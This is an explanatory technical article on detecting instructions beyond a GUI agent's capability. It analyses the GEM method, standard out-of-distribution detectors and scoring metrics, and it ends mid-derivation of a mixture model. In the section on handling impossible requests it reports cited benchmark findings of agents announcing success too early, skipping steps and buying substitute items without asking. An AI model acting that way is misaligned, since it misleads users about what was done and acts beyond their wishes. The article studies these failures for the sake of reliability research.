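# Detecting instructions beyond a GUI agent's capability

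## What does it mean for an instruction to exceed a GUI agent's capability?

A GUI agent is an AI model that carries out instructions by operating a graphical user interface (GUI), the icons, buttons and text fields people use to control phones and computers. For example, if a user writes "set an alarm for 6:00 PM", the agent reads screenshots, taps, types and scrolls until the clock app shows the alarm. Because the agent uses the same interface as a person, app makers do not need to build anything special for it. Researchers usually call a GUI agent that operates a desktop computer a computer-use agent.

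These agents now handle most everyday requests. In *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), developers at Alibaba tested their agent on real Android phones with 409 tasks written by people. It completed 92.2% of them, excluding runs spoiled by a CAPTCHA, a dropped connection or a similar fault. The remaining failures matter because an agent that has gone wrong may keep acting. *GEM* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025; published at the AI conference AAAI in March 2026) gives the example of a phone agent that follows an instruction it cannot carry out, takes a wrong sequence of actions and resets the phone. The paper's method, Gaussian Embedding Modeling, is meant to catch such instructions before the agent acts on them.

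The phone-reset case can be described as an instruction that exceeded the agent's capability, but that description covers several different situations, and a method that detects one may miss another.

### The agent's loop

Write $x$ for the user's instruction and $s_t$ for the screenshot at step $t$. At each step the agent $F$ predicts one action from the two:

$$a_t = F(s_t, x)$$

The device executes $a_t$, the screen changes, and the agent takes a new screenshot $s_{t+1}$. In the alarm example, $s_0$ might be the home screen and $a_0$ a tap on the clock icon. Then $s_1$ is the clock app and $a_1$ is a tap on the alarm tab. The loop runs until the agent marks the instruction complete or reaches a maximum of $T$ steps.

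Current agents add to this scheme but keep its basic structure. In *UI-Mate* (2026), a report on Tencent's computer-use agent, the model also receives its own recent responses, writes out its reasoning before each action, and can issue several actions in one turn. An agent can reach the end of the loop without completing the task, and its own record of the run is not enough to establish whether it succeeded, so Tencent's developers run a separate program that inspects the final state of the machine.

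Alibaba's agent can click, double-click, long-press, type, drag, open an app, press a system button or wait. It can also run text commands and call outside services. It can stop to ask the user a question, or end the task with a status of success or failure. Wu and colleagues also list an "impossible" action in their agent's prompt. A typical agent therefore has a way to decline, but whether it does so when it should is an open question.

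### How developers build an agent

Developers almost never train a GUI agent from scratch. They start from a backbone, a large model already trained on huge collections of images and text, and train it further on trajectories, which are step-by-step recordings of a person or another agent completing a task. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on generating such recordings, follows this pattern, training three publicly available vision-language backbones of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters each on the same kind of data.

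The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. The model receives a recorded screenshot and instruction and assigns a probability to every possible next action, and training adjusts the model so that the recorded action becomes more probable. In simplified form, the quantity to minimise is

$$-\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid s_t, x)$$

If the model assigns the recorded action a probability of 0.5, that step adds 0.69 to the total, compared with only 0.11 at a probability of 0.9. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks in live environments and training reinforces the behaviour that led to success. Both Alibaba and Tencent use this two-stage process. Recordings of completed tasks probably contain few moments when the agent should have given up, so fine-tuning on them alone teaches it little about when to stop.

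Wu and colleagues built their test agent on a smaller scale by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-7B model on AITZ, a dataset of 18,643 pairs of screens and actions covering more than 70 Android apps. Inputs that resemble those training pairs are in-distribution (ID) for this agent, and inputs that differ markedly from them are out-of-distribution (OOD).

Judging whether one input resembles another requires a measure of distance between them, and most detectors compute it from the model's internal representations. A neural network processes its input in a stack of layers (28 in Qwen2-VL-7B), and each layer represents the input as a long list of numbers, called the input's embedding at that layer. We can treat an embedding as a point in a high-dimensional space, where inputs that the model represents similarly lie close together. GEM uses the distance between a new input's embedding and the centroid,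 which is the average of all the training embeddings.

### What the detector decides

A detector in this setting is a function that runs before each action. Wu and colleagues define it as

$$f_{\text{OOD}}(s_t, x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the pair } (s_t, x) \text{ is out-of-distribution} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When the value is 1, the agent stops at once and alerts the user. When it is 0, the agent predicts and carries out its next action.

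The function takes both the instruction and the current screen as input, so its output can change during a task even if the instruction doesn't. For an ordinary instruction like "Set an alarm for 6:00 PM", the detector should return 0 on the home screen. If the agent then opens a newly installed clock app with a layout unlike anything in the training recordings, the detector may return 1. A warning can therefore arrive after the agent has already acted, which hardly matters for an alarm but might for a half-completed bank transfer.

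The definition also leaves out the history of the run. Alibaba's Qwen-UI-Agent report reviewed every failed run of another model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, on two sets of real-phone tasks, and attributed 14.3% of the failures to loops in which the model repeated an action that had no effect. If the screen stays the same, a detector that receives only $s_t$ and $x$ gets the same input on the tenth attempt as on the first, so it returns the same answer even though the agent is stuck.

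### Unfamiliar, unskilled or impossible

An instruction can be a bad one for an agent to act on for three reasons. The input may be unfamiliar, meaning unlike the training data. The agent may lack the skill, meaning that this particular model gets this input wrong. Or the request may be impossible regardless of the model, because nobody could carry it out on this device in its current state.

The alarm shows how they come apart. Take an agent whose training recordings include many sessions with the phone's standard clock app.

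- The owner installs a different clock app. Its colours and layout are new to the agent, but it has a plus button and a box for typing the time, and the agent sets the alarm correctly. The input was unfamiliar and nothing else was wrong.
- Another new app sets the time with a spinning wheel. The agent swipes too far, then too far back, and never lands on 6:00. Here the input is unfamiliar and the agent also lacks the skill.
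- The standard app turns out to have the same kind of wheel, and the agent overshoots there too, despite all those recordings. The screen is familiar and the skill is missing.
- The owner asks for an alarm that reads out the weather. The standard app has no such option. The agent has seen this screen many times and sets ordinary alarms without trouble, but the request is impossible.

Scroll wheels, sliders and date pickers accounted for 9.1% of the failures in Alibaba's review. Typically, the agent kept swiping a fixed length and overshot in both directions.

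*Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) measures how far an agent's unfamiliarity with an app can be distinguished from a lack of skill. Its benchmark keeps the user's goal fixed and changes only the app. For example, setting an alarm for 6:00 PM is the same task in every clock app, and the agent succeeds if an enabled alarm exists at that time, regardless of the steps it took. The benchmark excludes impossible requests by including a combination of task and app only if a person could finish it using the same six basic actions as the agent. Eleven agents given only the instruction succeeded on 38.7% of tasks in the apps of AndroidWorld, an established benchmark, and on 27.3% in new apps with the same function.

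So the agents do worse in new apps, but they still completed more than a quarter of the tasks there, and they failed on about six in ten in the original apps. A detector that halted the agent in every new app and never in an original one would have prevented all of those successes and missed all of those failures. Tran and colleagues caution that nobody outside the companies knows what most of these agents saw in training, so some of the apps that were new to the benchmark may have been familiar to some of the agents.

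For impossibility, Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, offer a formal definition. An instruction $q$ is feasible in the current context $g_t$ (the screenshot plus the history so far) when

$$V(q, g_t) = L(q) \wedge C(q, g_t)$$

holds. $L(q)$ means that the instruction makes sense in itself. $C(q, g_t)$ means that the current context supports it, and the instruction is infeasible if either part fails. "Click the delete button to save the file" fails the first part. "Click the red button", on a screen where every button is blue, fails the second, and it can do so on a screen that the agent has met a thousand times. In both cases Huang and colleagues count termination as the correct action.

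The second criterion applies to a single moment, which makes it stricter than the everyday sense of "impossible", since a button missing from the current screen may be one scroll away. The difference hardly matters for a command about the current screen, such as the one about the red button, but it matters for a task of twenty steps. The weather alarm is impossible only if no menu anywhere on the phone offers it, and an agent may have to search before it can tell.

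Researchers can also make a task impossible while keeping the agent's skill constant. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) does this with agents that call software tools instead of operating a screen. The researchers ran several agents on each task, then removed the tools that every successful run had used. Agents had already completed the task with those tools, so a general lack of skill cannot explain a failure afterwards. The method assumes that the task cannot be completed without the removed tools, which a handful of successful runs can suggest but not prove.

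On real devices, some obstacles are temporary. A lapsed login or a service outage blocks a request that could succeed ten minutes later. Alibaba's evaluation labels such runs "environment error", separate from success and agent failure. Five AI judges vote on each run, and their verdict matched human experts' labels on 92.8% of 666 runs.

### Handling an impossible request correctly

If the capability boundary separates inputs that an agent handles correctly from inputs that it does not, an impossible request can fall on either side. An agent that looks for the weather option, fails to find it and tells the owner so has handled the request correctly, even though the phone could not do what was asked.

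In practice, agents often fail to report a problem. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a study of hallucination in agents, gave its agents ways to do so, but they still invented interface elements, filled in the wrong fields, skipped steps they could not perform, or announced success too early. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for personalised phone agents, reports similar cases from shopping-style tasks in which the user's preferred item is unavailable. Some agents kept searching for it, while others bought a substitute without asking or left the item out and carried on.

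Sometimes the agent should ask the user a question rather than stop. Gong, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *VenusBench-Mobile*, include the instruction to delete "all 3 notes" in a folder that holds four. The agent can delete notes, but the user is wrong about how many there are, so the researchers expect the agent to ask what the user wants. The nine agents they tested succeeded on between 0% and 13.6% of tasks with such conflicts.

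### Where GEM's two categories fit

Part of the confusion between the conditions comes from the term "out-of-distribution". *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, defines the aim as detecting inputs from a distribution other than the training distribution, but also offers an alternative definition, inputs "to which the model cannot or does not want to generalize". An input can meet one definition without meeting the other, because the main one concerns the data and the alternative concerns the model. Researchers who want to target errors directly use the term "out-of-model-scope detection", which *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) defines as flagging the inputs that a particular model gets wrong.

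Wu and colleagues use "OOD" broadly when they motivate GEM, applying it to instructions that "violate environmental constraints" (impossible requests) or exceed the agent's current abilities (missing skills). Their formal definition is narrower and covers only pairs that depart from the training distribution. They connect the two by claiming that agents are prone to error on such pairs. This is plausible as a tendency, and the results from Tran and colleagues support it, but it does not make the conditions equivalent.

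They divide OOD instructions into two kinds. In internalization-OOD, the agent works in a particular setting, such as one type of phone or the display in a car, and acts as though the device had a function that it lacks. In extrapolation-OOD, the instruction involves an environment that has changed or grown, for example through a new third-party app. Going by these descriptions, internalization-OOD covers impossible requests, like the weather alarm, while extrapolation-OOD covers unfamiliar inputs that the agent may or may not handle. Neither category includes failures at feasible tasks on familiar screens.

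The experiments fit the categories less well. Wu and colleagues trained their agent on phone recordings. They use four other phone datasets to represent extrapolation-OOD and four sets of desktop and web tasks to represent internalization-OOD, reasoning that the agent has learned to operate only phones. But a desktop task can be done on a desktop, so the agent faces an unfamiliar screen there rather than a missing function. Both halves of the experiment therefore test unfamiliarity. The definition of internalization-OOD describes a phone that lacks the requested option, and the experiments leave that case largely untested.

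### Scoring a detector

Most detectors compute a suspicion score for each input and warn when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more false alarms, which are warnings on inputs the agent would have handled correctly, but fewer missed detections, where the detector should have warned and didn't.

Suppose a detector scores 20 familiar inputs and 5 unfamiliar ones. Assume for now that the agent handles every familiar input correctly and fails on every unfamiliar one. The familiar inputs score 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 200, and the unfamiliar ones score 85, 155, 195, 250 and 300.

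AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separate the groups, whatever the threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Here there are 5 × 20 = 100 pairs. The unfamiliar input at 85 scores higher than 8 familiar ones, the one at 155 higher than 15, the one at 195 higher than 19, and the last two higher than all 20. The unfamiliar input therefore scores higher in 82 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 82%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

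FPR95 (the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate) is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. Lower is better. Here the detector must accept 19 of the 20 familiar inputs, so it warns on anything above 190. It accepts the unfamiliar inputs at 85 and 155, so FPR95 is 2 out of 5, or 40%. Wu and colleagues treat "familiar" as the positive class, so a false positive in FPR95 is a missed detection, not a false alarm.

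At that threshold, the detector gives four warnings, three of them justified. Its precision (the share of warnings that are justified) is 75%, and its recall (the share of unfamiliar inputs that it catches) is 60%. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is about 67%. Accuracy is 22 out of 25, or 88%, but a detector that never gave a warning would score 80% on this mixture.

These figures are per screen, but users care about whole tasks. If the false alarm rate is 5% per screen and mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a task of 20 familiar screens is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. Consecutive screens resemble one another, so false alarms probably cluster and the real chance should be lower, though still well above 5%.

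An agent can also fail on familiar inputs and succeed on unfamiliar ones. Wu and colleagues label inputs by source, with test samples from AITZ counting as ID and samples from the other eight datasets as OOD, whether or not the agent would have acted correctly on them. Suppose the agent in the example would have acted correctly on the unfamiliar inputs at 85 and 195, but failed on three of the familiar inputs that the detector accepted. Two of the four warnings are now false alarms, and the detector catches two of the agent's six errors. AUROC is still 82% and FPR95 is still 40%, because neither depends on what the agent would have done.

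## Why do standard detectors work poorly on GUI agents?

Researchers developed ways to detect unfamiliar inputs long before GUI agents existed, mostly for image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. They later adapted these methods to models that write text. The methods fall into two families. Embedding-based detectors measure how far an input's embedding lies from the embeddings of the training inputs. Uncertainty-based detectors use the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs, on the theory that these will be more spread out when the input is unfamiliar.

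Before proposing GEM, Wu and colleagues tested five such detectors on their phone agent in a pilot study, and none did well. The paper offers several explanations, some much better supported than others.

### Measuring distance

The simplest embedding-based score is the ordinary (Euclidean) distance to the centroid:

$$d_\ell = \lVert e_\ell - \mu_\ell \rVert_2$$

Here $e_\ell$ is the new input's embedding at layer $\ell$ and $\mu_\ell$ is the centroid of the training embeddings at that layer. Two of the five detectors use this formula. One applies it to the last layer, and the other, "best layer", tries every layer and keeps the one with the highest AUROC on a validation set. Computing AUROC requires both in-distribution and OOD inputs, but a developer who doesn't know which apps people will install next year has no sample of OOD inputs. The best-layer results are therefore probably a little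 better than the detector would achieve in practice.

Euclidean distance also treats every direction alike. Suppose the training embeddings have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another. A new input 10 units from the centroid along the first axis is unremarkable, while one 10 units away along the second is ten standard deviations out. Both get a score of 10. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

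$$M_\ell = (e_\ell - \mu_\ell)^\top \Sigma_\ell^{-1} (e_\ell - \mu_\ell)$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma_\ell$ records how much the training embeddings vary in each direction and how the directions vary together. If the two axes are uncorrelated, the first input now scores 1 and the second scores 100. (Strictly, this is the squared distance. Leaving out the square root does not change which inputs rank highest.)

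In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) used this distance to detect unfamiliar inputs to image classifiers. They computed a centroid for each class and scored each image by its distance to the nearest one. They tested this on a network trained on ten kinds of object, with photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs. The basic version reached an AUROC of 93.92%, compared with 89.88% for the classifier's own confidence. Two refinements, one of which combined scores from several layers, raised the AUROC to 99.14%. They also found that earlier layers often detected unfamiliar images better than the final layer did.

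A model that writes text has no classes to compute centroids for, so Ren, Luo and colleagues (*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, 2022) fitted a single multidimensional bell curve to all the training inputs and measured each new input's distance from it. They also proposed a relative distance, which subtracts the input's distance to a broad background collection of text. An input then looks suspicious only if it is farther from the training data than from text in general. For a model trained to summarise BBC articles, the plain distance separated CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC ones with an AUROC of 65.1%, and the relative distance did so with 82.8%.

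The third embedding-based detector in the pilot study, the trajectory volatility or TV score, follows an input through the network. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*, defined it as the average change in Mahalanobis distance from one layer to the next:

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \lvert M_\ell - M_{\ell-1} \rvert$$

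An input whose distances at four successive layers are 5, 6, 5 and 6 has a score of 1, while one with distances of 5, 15, 4 and 18 has a score of about 11.7. The method did very well in mathematics. After Wang and colleagues trained the language model Llama 2 on simple arithmetic word problems, the TV score separated these problems from harder ones in algebra, geometry and other fields with an average AUROC of 98.76%, compared with 85.64% for the best older method.

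### Measuring confidence

The uncertainty family goes back to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* by Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016). Their detector treats a low probability for the classifier's most likely class as a warning sign. They knew that these probabilities were poor measures of confidence on their own. A classifier trained on handwritten digits gave its most likely digit an average probability of 91% when shown random noise. The detector still reached an AUROC of 90% on that noise, because the probabilities for real digits were usually even higher.

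A GUI agent's output is a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words, digits and symbols) that spells out an action. The two uncertainty-based detectors in the pilot study have the agent generate $k$ candidate sequences. The probability $P_j$ of candidate $j$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Top-k confidence is the largest of these:

$$\text{confidence} = \max_j P_j$$

Output entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the candidates:

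$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{k} \tilde{P}_j \log \tilde{P}_j, \qquad \tilde{P}_j = \frac{P_j}{\sum_i P_i}$$

Say the agent is setting an alarm and has three candidate actions: tap the plus button (0.6), tap the alarm tab (0.2) or scroll down (0.2). Its confidence is the highest probability, 0.6, and its entropy is 0.95. If the probabilities were 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy would be 0.39. Detectors treat an input as suspicious when confidence is low or entropy is high. Entropy is the older idea, and Hendrycks and Gimpel cite work on it from 1997. They also tried a closely related measure, and its results tracked those of the maximum probability.

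### The pilot study

Wu and colleagues tested the five detectors on their AITZ-trained agent, using the same ID and OOD datasets they used for GEM. Here they report results for desktop and browser tasks separately, with two datasets for each.

| Detector | AUROC: phone | AUROC: computer | AUROC: browser | FPR95: phone | FPR95: computer | FPR95: browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV score | 54.26 | 60.13 | 60.27 | 98.02 | 85.37 | 89.48 |
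| Last-layer distance | 50.94 | 64.31 | 67.51 | 76.48 | 68.73 | 74.58 |
| Best-layer distance | 76.14 | 89.72 | 89.77 | 48.92 | 45.60 | 31.75 |
| Top-k confidence | 67.07 | 57.51 | 57.40 | 85.10 | 93.59 | 94.41 |
| Output entropy | 67.07 | 57.51 | 57.40 | 92.69 | 86.22 | 86.73 |

(All values are percentages. A random score would have an FPR95 of 95.)

The best-layer distance detector performs best on every platform. It would count as good on computers and browsers and fair on phones by Hendrycks and Gimpel's rough AUROC scale, which they called debatable.

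With its threshold set to accept 95% of familiar screens, the detector would give five unnecessary warnings for every 100 familiar screens. It would also let the agent go ahead on 49 of every 100 unfamiliar screens on phones, 46 on computers and 32 in browsers.

A task in a new app usually involves several screens, so the detector has several chances to warn. If the misses on phones were independent, it would warn by the fourth unfamiliar screen about 94% of the time. But misses probably cluster just as false alarms do, so the detector would warn immediately in some new apps and never in others. The 95% setting only means that the detector lets the agent act on 95% of familiar screens, although Wu and colleagues describe it as maintaining 95% task success.

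Confidence and entropy, the last two rows of the table, have the same AUROC to two decimal places on all three platforms, which two different scores would almost never produce by chance. They also have the same accuracy on all eight datasets in the paper's later results. Most likely, both rank the inputs in the same order, but one row counts unfamiliar inputs as the positive class and the other counts familiar ones. Swapping the classes changes FPR95, precision and recall but not AUROC or accuracy. The AndroidControl figures fit this closely, because a single detector that flags 71.58% of the unfamiliar inputs and accepts 62.43% of the familiar ones reproduces the precision and recall in both rows. If this explanation is right, the study compares only four different detectors, and the two FPR95 figures are not comparable.

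### Crowded screens and varied instructions

Wu and colleagues argue that GUI inputs are unusually complex. A screen can hold dozens of buttons, labels and menus, and users phrase requests in many ways, so the embeddings are harder to model than those of ordinary images or text.

This is plausible, but the pilot study doesn't isolate it. A direct test would keep the app and the task fixed and vary the number of elements on the screen. The differences between platforms don't support it either, since the best-layer detector did far better on desktop programs and web pages than on phone screens, even though phone screens are usually no more crowded.

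Similarity to the training data explains that pattern more easily. The agent had trained on phone apps, so the OOD phone screens resembled its training data much more than desktop screens did. Ren and colleagues saw the same thing in summarisation, which doesn't involve screens. The plain distance reached only 65.1% on articles from other news outlets but 99.5% on chat conversations.

The choice of layer also matters a lot, which complexity can't explain. Using the best layer instead of the last one raises AUROC by 25 points on phones, 25 on computers and 22 on browsers, with the same formula and inputs. The ninth of 28 layers was the best in four of the eight datasets. AUROC generally rose with depth up to some point, fell, and then rose again in the last two layers. So the embeddings contain much of the information that separates the two kinds of input, but a detector that uses only the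 last layer misses it. Wu and colleagues suggest that later layers give more weight to task-specific features and less to general visual and textual ones, which would fit what Lee and colleagues found in image classifiers.

Some of the detectors' poor performance may also come from Euclidean distance rather than from GUI inputs. The pilot study uses Mahalanobis distance only as part of the TV score, and its five detectors include neither the single-layer nor the relative version.

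### Training data that forms groups

A centroid summarizes the training data well if the embeddings form one cloud around it. Wu and colleagues plotted the AITZ embeddings and saw several groups around the centroid instead of one. They expect even more groups for agents trained on many datasets.

Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) raised a similar problem for text generators in *RAINPROOF*. Mahalanobis distance assumes data with a single peak, and they found that this assumption failed in their setting. Image classifiers get around this by using one centroid per class, but text generators and GUI agents have no obvious classes.

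Groups cause particular trouble when the detector has one cut-off. The detectors in the pilot study choose theirs with the Youden index:

$$J(t) = \text{TPR}(t) - \text{FPR}(t)$$

The rule is to pick the threshold $t$ with the highest score, which is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector flags minus the share of familiar inputs that it flags. A perfect threshold scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. Like choosing the best layer, this requires some OOD examples.

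Now suppose that half of the familiar inputs lie about 20 units from the centroid and the other half about 60, while every unfamiliar input lies at about 40. A cut-off of 30 flags all of the unfamiliar inputs but also half of the familiar ones, so $J = 1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. A cut-off of 50 flags half of the familiar inputs and none of the unfamiliar ones, so $J = -0.5$. Above 60 or below 20, $J$ is 0. Maximizing the Youden index therefore leads to the cut-off of 30, which causes false alarms on half of the familiar screens. A detector that accepted two bands of distances, one around 20 and one around 60, would separate the two kinds of input perfectly, which is roughly what GEM's mixture model is for.

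The AUROC in this example is 50%, the same as guessing, because each unfamiliar input ranks above exactly half of the familiar ones. So groups can make a useful distance look worthless. The Youden index can't explain the pilot results, because neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on the cut-off it sets. That cut-off does affect the accuracy, precision and recall that the paper reports later.

It is unclear how much of the pilot result comes from groups. Even a small group could raise FPR95 sharply. If 10% of the familiar inputs formed a distant group and all the unfamiliar inputs fell between it and the rest, AUROC would be 90% but FPR95 would be 100%. Ordinary overlap also produces poor figures, however. Two bell curves of equal width that overlap enough to give an AUROC of 89.72% have an FPR95 of about 44%, close to the 45.60% observed on computers. Separating the two explanations would require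 seeing where the unfamiliar inputs fall, and the plot of the groups shows only AITZ.

### Similar reasoning on every task

The TV score dropped from 98.76% on mathematics to between 54% and 60% on GUI inputs. Wu and colleagues attribute this to GUI agents reasoning in much the same way whatever the task, so the path through the model's layers provides little information. As evidence, they show that the scores for AITZ and AndroidControl overlap almost completely.

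That overlap shows that the TV score failed but not why, and the original argument for the score makes the failure more puzzling. Wang and colleagues note that very different mathematical questions can have similar or identical answers. Both "1 + 3" and a calculus problem can have the answer 4, and nearly all answers use the same few digits and symbols. In their samples, 98.9% of output tokens in mathematics were repeats, compared with 66.4% in translation. They call this "pattern collapse". They reason that if inputs start far apart and end up close together, the paths between are more likely to differ, so the method should work for any task with this property, such as multiple-choice questions.

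A GUI agent's outputs look tightly constrained. Wu and colleagues had their agent choose from seven kinds of action and answer in one line, such as a click with two coordinates. By the original argument for the TV score, it should have had a good chance of working here.

The argument about paths may be too weak, because it implies only that paths will differ between inputs, not that they will differ between familiar and unfamiliar ones. For the latter, Wang and colleagues relied on their observation that in Llama 2, the embeddings of familiar problems settled down a few layers after the twentieth, while those of unfamiliar problems kept changing. They took this to mean that the model had largely finished reasoning about the familiar problems by then. If a fine-tuned phone agent's embeddings settle equally early on every screen, the score has no difference to detect. This would make the "similar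 reasoning" explanation more precise, and one could check it by plotting the change at each layer for AITZ and the other datasets.

The two papers may also have tested different scores. Wang and colleagues average the change in distance between neighbouring layers. The formula printed in the GEM paper first replaces each embedding with a difference across neighbouring layers, then averages the distances, not their changes. The first step resembles an optional smoothing technique that gave mixed results in Wang and colleagues' paper. In a test that used Llama 2 to distinguish its training problems from other arithmetic word problems, smoothing cut the AUROC from 92.64% to 56.99%. If the experiments on GUI agents followed the printed formula, the change of formula may explain part of the TV score's sharp drop.

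### A small set of actions

Wu and colleagues attribute the poor performance of confidence and entropy to the agent's outputs. When they plotted the output embeddings for AITZ and for OS-Kairos, one of the OOD phone datasets, most of the points were mixed together. An agent in an unfamiliar app still has to click, type or scroll, so its outputs look much like those it produces in any other app.

The output format probably makes matters worse. A click command surrounds the word "CLICK" and the coordinates, which depend on the screen, with brackets and labels that are always the same. A fine-tuned agent will give these brackets and labels a probability close to 1 on any input, so they lengthen the sequence but add almost no information.

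Even so, a small output vocabulary doesn't fully explain why these detectors fail, because they can also fail on free text and sometimes work when the vocabulary is tiny. Ren and colleagues tested perplexity, a standard measure of how improbable a text is under a model, on their BBC summariser. Its AUROC on CNN and Daily Mail articles was 42.4%, worse than guessing, because perplexity was on average lower for these unfamiliar articles than for the BBC ones. Wang and colleagues tested perplexity in mathematics, where the output vocabulary is tiny, and it reached 85.64% on the harder problems. It fell to 59.35% on other arithmetic word problems with equally short numerical answers.

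In all these cases, confidence depends on how strongly the model favors one next output, which it can do even when the input is unfamiliar. For example, an agent may be confident about where to tap in a new clock app with a large plus button, but unsure which of two similar switches to tap on a familiar settings page. Low confidence would then be a poor sign of unfamiliarity, though it could still help predict mistakes.

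### Predicting wrong clicks

There is now good evidence on how well detectors catch GUI agents' mistakes. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tests 27 detection methods on four models with inspectable internals: two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, and two models specialised for interfaces, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and POINTS-GUI-G-8B. Each model was tested on four datasets. For each item, the model receives a screenshot and an instruction and names one point to click, which is correct if it lands inside the box around the right element. Accuracy ranged from 15.2% to 95.5% across the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

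Here, AUROC is the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen incorrect click a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one, regardless of whether the screen resembles the training data. It had a different meaning in the pilot study.

The difference is clearest on the ScreenSpot benchmark, which both papers use in some version. Wu and colleagues count every ScreenSpot screen as OOD, so a perfect detector would flag them all. On the version that Kumar and colleagues use, POINTS-GUI-G-8B clicks correctly 95.5% of the time, so a perfect detector would rank the 4.5% of cases it gets wrong above the rest. A method could do very well at one of these tasks and be useless at the other. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated them as separate problems in 2016.

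Output probabilities work much better for this second job. The best method based on them alone had an AUROC between 66.4% and 87.3%, depending on the model and dataset, whereas confidence and entropy reached only 57% to 67% in the pilot study. The comparison is rough because the models and data differ. But these agents' outputs are also short and formulaic, yet their probabilities evidently still carry information about errors.

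Methods based on the models' internal states did better still, coming first in 13 of the 16 combinations. Across the combinations, the best method of any kind scored between 76.4% and 88.9%. It was usually a small classifier that Kumar and colleagues trained to recognise wrong clicks from the model's last-layer embedding. These classifiers had an advantage over the detectors in the pilot study because they learned from labelled correct and incorrect clicks drawn from the same dataset as the test items. Nobody would have such labels yet for a newly installed app.

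Plain Mahalanobis distance performed near chance, at 38.6% to 58.1%. The relative version from Ren and colleagues beat it in all 16 combinations, scoring between 68.1% and 86.3%. These results are for detecting wrong clicks, not unfamiliar inputs, but they are a good reason to try the relative version on GEM's datasets too, since the results of a pilot study can depend heavily on which variant of a standard method it uses.

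Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the methods that work best for one model and dataset work best for others. They ranked the methods for each combination of model and dataset, then compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.79 for the same model on different datasets and 0.69 for different models on the same dataset. They also tested three commercial models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The makers of these models do not expose embeddings or output probabilities, so only eight methods could be used, such as sampling several clicks to see whether they agree, or asking the model how sure it is. The average correlation between the larger Qwen model and the commercial ones was 0.08.

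Results for the commercial models also varied a great deal. On ScreenSpot, asking Gemini for its confidence gave an AUROC of 96.6%, the highest in the benchmark. Asking Claude Sonnet the same question on the same dataset gave 52.4%.

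## How does a mixture model over embedding distances decide when to stop?

GEM keeps the simplest of the standard scores, the ordinary distance to the centroid, but replaces the single cut-off with several bell curves fitted to the distances of the training inputs. It lets the agent act only when a new input's distance falls near the middle of one of these curves.

### From training pairs to distances

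The procedure starts once the developer has finished training the agent. GEM runs each training pair $(s_i, x_i)$, a screenshot and an instruction, through the agent again and takes its embedding $e_i$ at an encoder layer. Wu and colleagues don't specify how they combine the vectors for separate image patches and words into one embedding, though averaging is a common choice. For $k$ training pairs, the centroid and the distances are

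$$\mu = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i, \qquad d_i = \lVert e_i - \mu \rVert_2$$

From here on, GEM uses only the distances. This reduces each embedding, typically a thousand numbers or more, to a single number, and the training set to a list of $k$ numbers.

This means the method adds little computing time. Wu and colleagues found that it added 0.18 hours (about 11 minutes) to 3.63 hours of training, and 0.05 seconds to 0.77 seconds of testing. Computing embeddings presumably takes most of the 11 minutes, since fitting a few bell curves to a list of numbers takes seconds.

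GEM sets its boundaries from familiar inputs alone, whereas the baselines need OOD examples to choose a cut-off. The developer still has to choose the layer and the width of the accepted ranges.

### Fitting the bell curves

A Gaussian mixture model treats the distances as draws from $m$ bell curves, called components. Component $j$ has a mean $\mu_j$ (a distance, unlike the centroid $\mu$, which is a vector), a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ and a weight $\pi_j$, the share of the data that it accounts for. The weights add up to 1. The density at distance $d$ is

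$$p(d) = \pi_1 \phi_1(d) + \dots + \pi_m \phi_m(d)$$

where $\phi_j(d)$ is the height at $d$ of a bell curve with mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$. The aim is to find the parameters that make the observed distances most probable, which means maximising the log-likelihood:

$$\log \mathcal{L}_m = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p(d_i)$$

Calculating a component's mean requires knowing which distances belong to that component, which in turn depends on the mean. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm starts from a guess and alternates between estimating which distances belong to each component and recalculating the means.

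The expectation step holds the components fixed and divides each distance among them in proportion to how well they explain it:

$$\gamma_{ij} = \frac{\pi_j \phi_j(d_i)}{p(d_i)}$$

The maximisation step holds these shares fixed and recalculates the components as weighted averages:

$$\pi_j = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} \gamma_{ij}, \qquad \mu_j = \frac{\sum_i \gamma_{ij} d_i}{\sum_i \gamma_{ij}}, \qquad \sigma_j^2 = \frac{\sum_i \gamma_{ij}(d_i - \mu_j)^2}{\sum_i \gamma_{ij}}$$

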